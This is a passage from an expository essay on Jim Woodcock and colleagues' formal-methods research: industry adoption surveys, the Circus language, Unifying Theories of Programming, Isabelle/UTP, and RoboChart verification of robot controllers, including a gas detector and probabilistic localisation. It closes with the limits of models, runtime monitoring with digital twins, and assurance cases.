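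Its respondents rated scalability as the toughest obstacle, and those who had used formal methods in practice were more worried about it than those who had not. At least some of the doubt therefore comes from experience, which counts against the 2019 paper's claim that practitioners' "exaggerated scepticism" is partly to blame for slow adoption.

*Formal Methods in Industry* (2024), by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, described successful uses well beyond safety-critical systems, including cloud computing at Amazon and chip-making machines at ASML. They chose cases from their own expertise and aimed to persuade universities to teach formal methods. The review appeared in the journal Woodcock then edited, and its authors included Sampaio, who co-edited Woodcock's Festschrift. Like the 2009 survey, it is better evidence of the range of uses than of typical results.

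The review shows that the gap in cost data was still there fifteen years after the 2009 survey. Its authors knew of only one proper cost-benefit analysis of formal methods, for a railway application. The next best evidence they report is a poll of 130 experts in the field:

| When do formal methods pay for themselves? | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 15% |
| In the medium and long term | 58.5% |
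| In the long term only | 12.3% |
| Never | 2.3% |
| No opinion | 11.5% |

These opinions come from people who have built careers on formal methods. Their complaints are more persuasive, since they had less reason to exaggerate them. Among them, 71.5% said that engineers lack proper training, and 66.9% said that academic tools have limitations and are not professionally maintained. The 2009 respondents had also complained about tools.

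The evidence that model checking has grown looks stronger. Ter Beek and colleagues cite a review of 328 research papers on railways, of which 47% used model checking and 19.5% theorem proving. The sample covers research papers rather than industrial projects, but it was selected systematically and not through personal contacts.

Huang and colleagues set a stricter standard than the 2009 survey, which accepted projects that had used formal methods only for part of the work. They required a mathematical proof that the software had specified properties. They also required the software to be publicly available on the web or, failing that, strong evidence that several users ran it in production. Of 65 candidates, 32 passed, and the team confirmed that 21 of these were still active. Microsoft's hypervisor, one of the Repository's pilot projects, is on the list.

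The study gives the verification effort for 24 of the systems, ranging from three person-months for CoCon, a conference management system, to 250 person-years for software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Thirteen of the 24 took two person-years or less, so verification does not always require enormous effort. But the list would exclude projects that abandoned their proofs, and the figures do not show how much work it would have taken to achieve the same quality by other means.

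Neither review offers much support for the idea that robots would create an opening for formal methods. Robotics is not among the eight application areas that ter Beek and colleagues cover in detail, or among Huang's nine categories. However, Huang's team stopped collecting candidates in October 2021, which left little time for the 2019 proposals to reach a product.

There are more signs of methods being combined. The developers of a Dutch tunnel control system, one of Huang's 32, used one tool to check a model of the design and another to verify the Java code. Researchers working on part of China's train control system used separate notations for its discrete and continuous behaviour, and verified the two together.

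## Verifying robots and cyber-physical systems at York and Aarhus

The 2019 argument for combining methods drew on work Woodcock had been doing since the early 2000s, when he and Ana Cavalcanti designed Circus. They worked together at Kent and then at York. Others led much of the later work. Cavalcanti led the robotics programme, Simon Foster the proof software, and Kangfeng Ye the work on probability.

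### Circus

Z cannot directly express when a system offers an operation or in what order events happen, while CSP is clumsy for complicated data. Other researchers had already combined Z with CSP. Oliveira, Cavalcanti and Woodcock explain in *A UTP semantics for Circus* (2009) that Circus was designed because they knew of no such combination with a refinement calculus, a set of laws for turning a specification into code step by step.

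Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock, in *A Refinement Strategy for Circus*, use the example of a buffer that stores up to *maxbuff* numbers and releases them in the order they arrived. Two lines describe how it takes one in:

```
InputCmd = [ ΔBufferState; x? : ℕ |
             size < maxbuff ∧ buff′ = buff ⁀ ⟨x?⟩ ∧ size′ = size + 1 ]

Input    = size < maxbuff & input?x → InputCmd
```

InputCmd is ordinary Z and adds the new number to the end of the list. Input uses CSP to control when that happens. While there is room, the buffer accepts a number *x* on the channel *input* and then carries out InputCmd. The test `size < maxbuff` appears in both lines. In Input it makes a full buffer refuse the number, so the sender has to wait, whereas in InputCmd it is a precondition, and running the operation on a full buffer could have unpredictable results.

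The three authors then refine the buffer into a distributed design. A buffer with five places becomes a cache for the oldest number and a ring of four places for the rest. They link the two designs with a retrieve relation, as Stepney and Cooper did for Mondex, and provide forwards and backwards rules.

Woodcock and Cavalcanti published the first formal meaning for Circus in 2002 by translating it into Z. This let people analyse particular specifications with existing tools, but it could not express general laws about Circus. Marcel Oliveira and colleagues replaced it with a meaning in UTP and proved more than 92% of the 146 refinement laws that Oliveira had proposed in earlier work, drawing on industrial case studies.

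### Programs as predicates

In UTP, a program is a predicate, a statement that is true or false of observations made before and after it runs. As in Z, *x* is the value before and *x′* the value after. If the only variables are *x* and *y*, the assignment `x := x + 1` means:

x′ = x + 1 ∧ y′ = y

A specification is also a predicate, so refinement is implication. A program *P* refines a specification *S* if [P ⇒ S], where the square brackets mean "for all values of the variables". In *A Tutorial Introduction to Designs in Unifying Theories of Programming*, Woodcock and Cavalcanti use the specification x′ > x ∧ y′ = y and the assignment x := x + 1 as an example. If *x* starts at 5, the specification allows any larger final value, and the assignment produces 6. The assignment refines the specification because x + 1 is always greater than x and *y* doesn't change.

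This simple version goes wrong for programs that never finish. An endless loop places no restriction on the final values, so a loop followed by `x := 3` turns out to mean the same as `x := 3` alone. On a real computer, the assignment would never run. Hoare and He solved this with the *design*, which has a precondition *P* and a postcondition *Q*:

(P ⊢ Q) = (ok ∧ P ⇒ ok′ ∧ Q)

Here *ok* means the program has started, and *ok′* means it has finished. *P* is what the programmer may assume at the start, and *Q* is what must be true at the end. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". So if the program starts when *P* holds, it must finish with *Q* true. If *P* is false, any behaviour is allowed, including running for ever.

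The Pay operation from the Z purse could become the design

amount ≤ balance ⊢ balance′ = balance − amount

If the purse holds too little money, the program may do anything. A better program makes the payment if there is enough money and otherwise leaves the balance unchanged. It refines the design because it works from more starting states and still gives the required result in every state the design covers. In general, P₂ ⊢ Q₂ refines P₁ ⊢ Q₁ if both [P₁ ⇒ P₂] and [P₁ ∧ Q₂ ⇒ Q₁] hold.

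Describing programs that interact requires more observations. For Circus these include *tr*, the sequence of events so far, and *ref*, the events the program is refusing. Each theory also has "healthiness conditions" that rule out impossible behaviour. One requires *tr* to be the beginning of *tr′*, because a program cannot undo an event. In a theory with a clock, another prevents time from running backwards. Refinement is still implication in all these theories, so researchers can combine results about data, interaction and time.

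The observations can also be physical. In *UTP by Example*, Woodcock and Foster (2017) model a gas whose pressure *p*, volume *V* and temperature *k* must satisfy p × V = k. Given p = 10, V = 5 and k = 100, the model's healthiness function changes *k* to 50. This makes the description consistent, but checking whether it is true of a particular gas would require measuring the gas's temperature.

### Machine-checked proof

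Isabelle is a theorem prover. *Unifying Theories of Reactive Design Contracts* (2017) states that its architecture ensures that all theories developed in it are sound relative to the axioms of higher-order logic. Isabelle/UTP makes UTP available in Isabelle. Foster led the project, and the main account of it is *Unifying Semantic Foundations for Automated Verification Tools in Isabelle/UTP* (2019), by Foster, Baxter and colleagues, with Woodcock as the fourth of five authors.

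The tool represents a program as a function that takes a before-state and an after-state and returns true or false. It defines assignment, sequencing and choice in the same way, so the laws of programming become theorems that Isabelle can check. A claim about refinement becomes an ordinary implication, which Isabelle's automatic methods can try to prove.

Some laws depend on which variables a program mentions. Swapping the order of `x := 1` and `y := 2` makes no difference, but swapping `x := 1` and `y := x` can change the final value of *y*. The law can be stated correctly only if the logic can express that two variables are independent. Earlier systems either couldn't do this easily or did it with weaker automation.

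Foster and his colleagues adapted the lens, an idea from database research. A lens is a pair of functions, one that reads a part of the state and one that overwrites it. Two variables are independent if their lenses cover separate parts of the state.

Isabelle/UTP merged two earlier lines of work, one begun by Oliveira, Cavalcanti and Woodcock in a different prover and the other by a French group in Isabelle. Woodcock's work therefore predates the tool, though the lens-based design is mainly associated with Foster.

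Machine checking removes one weakness of the original Mondex proof, but it does not show that the definitions describe what the engineers meant.

### A gas detector, from diagram to proof

RoboChart lets robot engineers draw their control software as state machines, a kind of diagram many of them already use. Its companion program, RoboTool, translates the diagrams into mathematics. Woodcock wrote the reference manual with five others, including Alvaro Miyazawa, the first author. Woodcock did not co-write the 2017 paper that introduced model checking for the language.

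Foster, Baxter and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Verification of State Machines with Reactive Designs and Isabelle/UTP*, with Woodcock again as a co-author, verify part of a robot that searches for dangerous chemicals. The controller, GasAnalysis, works like this:

1. In the state NoGas, it waits for sensor readings.
2. In Analysis, it decides whether the readings show gas. If they don't, it sends *resume* and goes back to NoGas.
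3. If they do, it moves to GasDetected and calculates the intensity. At or above a threshold, it sends *stop* and finishes.
4. Below the threshold, it works out where the gas is coming from, sends *turn*, and waits in Reading for new readings to analyse.

The diagram becomes a loop with one branch for each state that is not final. A variable called *actv* records the current state. In simplified form, the branch for Analysis is:

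```
actv = Analysis →
    sts := analysis(gs) ;
    (   sts = noGas  &  resume → actv := NoGas
      □ sts = gasD   &  actv := GasDetected )
```

The readings are in *gs*, and the result of analysing them is in *sts*. The box □ marks a choice between the two exits, each of which can be taken only if its condition is true.

The team wanted to show that the controller cannot deadlock, or get stuck with no possible next event. In UTP terms, whenever the program is waiting, at least one event must be outside *ref*, the set of events it refuses. The team's induction theorem reduces this to checking the start of the machine and each non-final state separately.

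Isabelle generated six goals for GasAnalysis. A specialised proof method split them into 18 smaller goals and proved 15 of them automatically. The team proved the other three with Sledgehammer, which calls external provers and has Isabelle check their answers, so nobody had to write a proof by hand.

One of the last three goals required *noGas* and *gasD* to be the only possible results of the analysis. If an engineer added a third result for a faulty sensor but forgot to draw an exit for it, the controller would get stuck in Analysis. The check would then fail and reveal the problem.

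The proof covers lists of readings of any length, whereas a model checker would have to restrict the data to a small finite set. But freedom from deadlock is a weak property, because a controller could satisfy it and still send *resume* whenever it found gas, or use a bad formula for intensity.

The method also handled only a subset of RoboChart, without timing or nested states. It used a simpler semantics than the official one, which treats states and variables as parallel CSP processes. The paper proposes a way to link the two semantics but does not carry it out.

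RoboChart's users can choose between three tools, depending on the question:

| Tool | Contribution | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FDR | Compares all behaviours of a CSP model with a specification | The model must be finite, usually with small data types |
| PRISM | Calculates probabilities in models with random choices | It assumes that no input comes from outside the model |
| Isabelle | Proves properties of models with unlimited data | Automatic proof may fail, and then a person has to help |

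Ye, Foster and Woodcock (2023) report in *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* that a version of FDR running on a cluster of computers can handle about 10²⁰ states by compressing them to 10¹². A single unrestricted whole-number variable exceeds this limit because it has infinitely many possible values.

### Probability and uncertainty

Engineers often program robots to make random choices. A robot without a map, for example, may wander at random until it finds something. In *Probabilistic modelling and verification using RoboChart and PRISM*, Ye, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2021) added to RoboChart a junction whose exits each have a stated probability, and an automatic translation into PRISM.

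Ye and Woodcock (2024) then created RoboCertProb, a language close to English for asking questions about these models. It also lets engineers describe inputs from the robot's surroundings, which overcomes PRISM's main limitation. They used it to analyse the controllers of two real robots, a factory painting robot and one that treats crops with ultraviolet light.

Their introductory example also shows how easily a model can differ from its description. A robot flips a coin to decide whether to step left or right. The text defines a parameter as the probability of heads, which sends the robot right, but the model uses it as the probability of stepping left. This makes no difference if the coin is fair, but if it is biased, PRISM would correctly analyse a different robot from the one described.

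A robot can also be uncertain because it lacks information. *Probabilistic unifying relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty* (Ye, Woodcock and Foster, 2023) models a robot that estimates its position in a circular room with doors at positions 0 and 2 and a blank wall at position 1. The robot's sensor is four times more likely to be right than wrong.

Suppose it starts with no idea of its position, detects a door, moves one place on, and then detects a wall. Its beliefs change as follows:

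| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After detecting a door | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| After moving one place | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| After detecting a wall | 19% | 76% | 5% |

The door reading multiplies the weights of positions 0 and 2 by four. The move shifts every weight one place round the room. The wall reading then multiplies the weight of position 1 by four, giving weights of 4, 16 and 1. The probability that the robot is at the wall is now 16/21, or about 76%.

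The underlying theory comes from Eric Hehner, who showed how to treat probabilistic programs as predicates. Ye, Woodcock and Foster made it precise enough for a theorem prover by turning true statements into 1 and false ones into 0, so that ordinary arithmetic can combine them with probabilities.

They also gave a meaning to loops with no fixed number of repetitions, such as throwing two dice until they match. They proved that, under certain conditions, such a loop has only one possible meaning. Someone can then propose that meaning and have Isabelle check it, without calculating the limit of an infinite sequence. They verified all six of the paper's examples in Isabelle/UTP.

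### When the model does not fit the robot

All these proofs are about models. If the real door sensor is only twice as likely to be right as wrong, the same readings justify just 57% confidence that the robot is at the wall. The theorem that gave 76% is still correct for the model, but the model doesn't accurately describe this robot.

RoboChart reduces a physical robot to variables, events and operations, so a proof may assume that a command to move actually moves the robot. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a nuclear inspection vehicle whose verification depends on similar assumptions about hardware. A software "safety wrapper" intercepts commands and blocks those that are unsafe at the current hazard level. FDR can check the wrapper's logic and timing, but if the radiation detector reads too low, the wrapper can follow its rules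 and still let the vehicle drive into danger.

Simulation is one of the York group's approaches. A companion language, RoboSim, adds a model of the robot's body and movement and connects it to the control software, so that engineers can analyse the two together. This analysis covers more possible failures, but the physical model needs accurate figures for properties such as friction and weight.

Ye, Foster and Woodcock described another kind of simulation in 2023. They turned RoboChart models of the chemical detector and a patrol robot into programs that people can run with sensor inputs they choose. This exposed several problems in one of the models. Such simulation helps engineers notice when a model does not behave as they intended, but not when the hardware behaves differently from the model.

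Woodcock's European projects with Peter Gorm Larsen addressed larger systems. COMPASS, which John Fitzgerald of Newcastle led from 2011, dealt with groups of independently run systems that have to work together. It produced CML, a modelling language that builds on CSP and has its semantics defined in UTP.

INTO-CPS followed in 2015 and linked tools for modelling software with tools for modelling machinery. In a linked simulation, each tool runs its own model for a short time step, the tools exchange values, and the process repeats. The control software may not react to a change until the next exchange, so a longer step can delay its reaction.

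Aarhus University's records list Woodcock as manager of INTO-CPS. Larsen coordinated the project as a whole, so the entry probably refers to York's part of it. The same records list Cavalcanti as manager of the main robotics projects and Woodcock as a collaborator. The University of York's page for the Circus group also links the long-term plan for RoboCalc, the project behind RoboChart, to Cavalcanti's research chair.

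Testing the real robot is the most direct way to find out whether a model fits it. The York group has worked on deriving tests from Circus models, which gives engineers a systematic way to choose tests. But engineers can run only a limited number of them, and a robot that behaves well on a dry floor may slip on a wet one.

Runtime monitoring uses digital twins to continue the comparison after the robot has gone into service. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) describes the approach in RoboSAPIENS, a project on robots that change their own behaviour. The twin combines a model of the robot with software that compares the model with the robot's latest state and looks for conditions outside the robot's normal range. The robot must also verify a planned change before making it.

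A monitor can catch a mismatch that nobody predicted, but it may also miss one or raise a false alarm. A correct warning helps only if the robot has time to respond and a safe way to do so. Stopping, for example, is usually safe for a warehouse robot but not for a drone in flight.

Woodcock's own contribution to digital twins is harder to establish than his work on UTP. In 2023 he wrote a six-page article with Larsen and Fitzgerald on engineering trustworthy digital twins. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) cites it alongside more recent work, by Larsen and others but not Woodcock, on changing, while a system runs, the properties that a monitor checks.

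The most complete recent combination of the York tools also comes from Woodcock's colleagues. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automatically translate requirements in structured English into formal properties. FDR, PRISM or Isabelle then checks each property, and the result goes into the robot's assurance case. When the design changes, the tools can repeat the checks, although a person still has to write any new requirements.

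They tried this on four systems, including a robot that removes screws and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. An assurance case can also include assumptions that the tools cannot prove. One assumption in the example they use to introduce the format is "All hazards have been identified".
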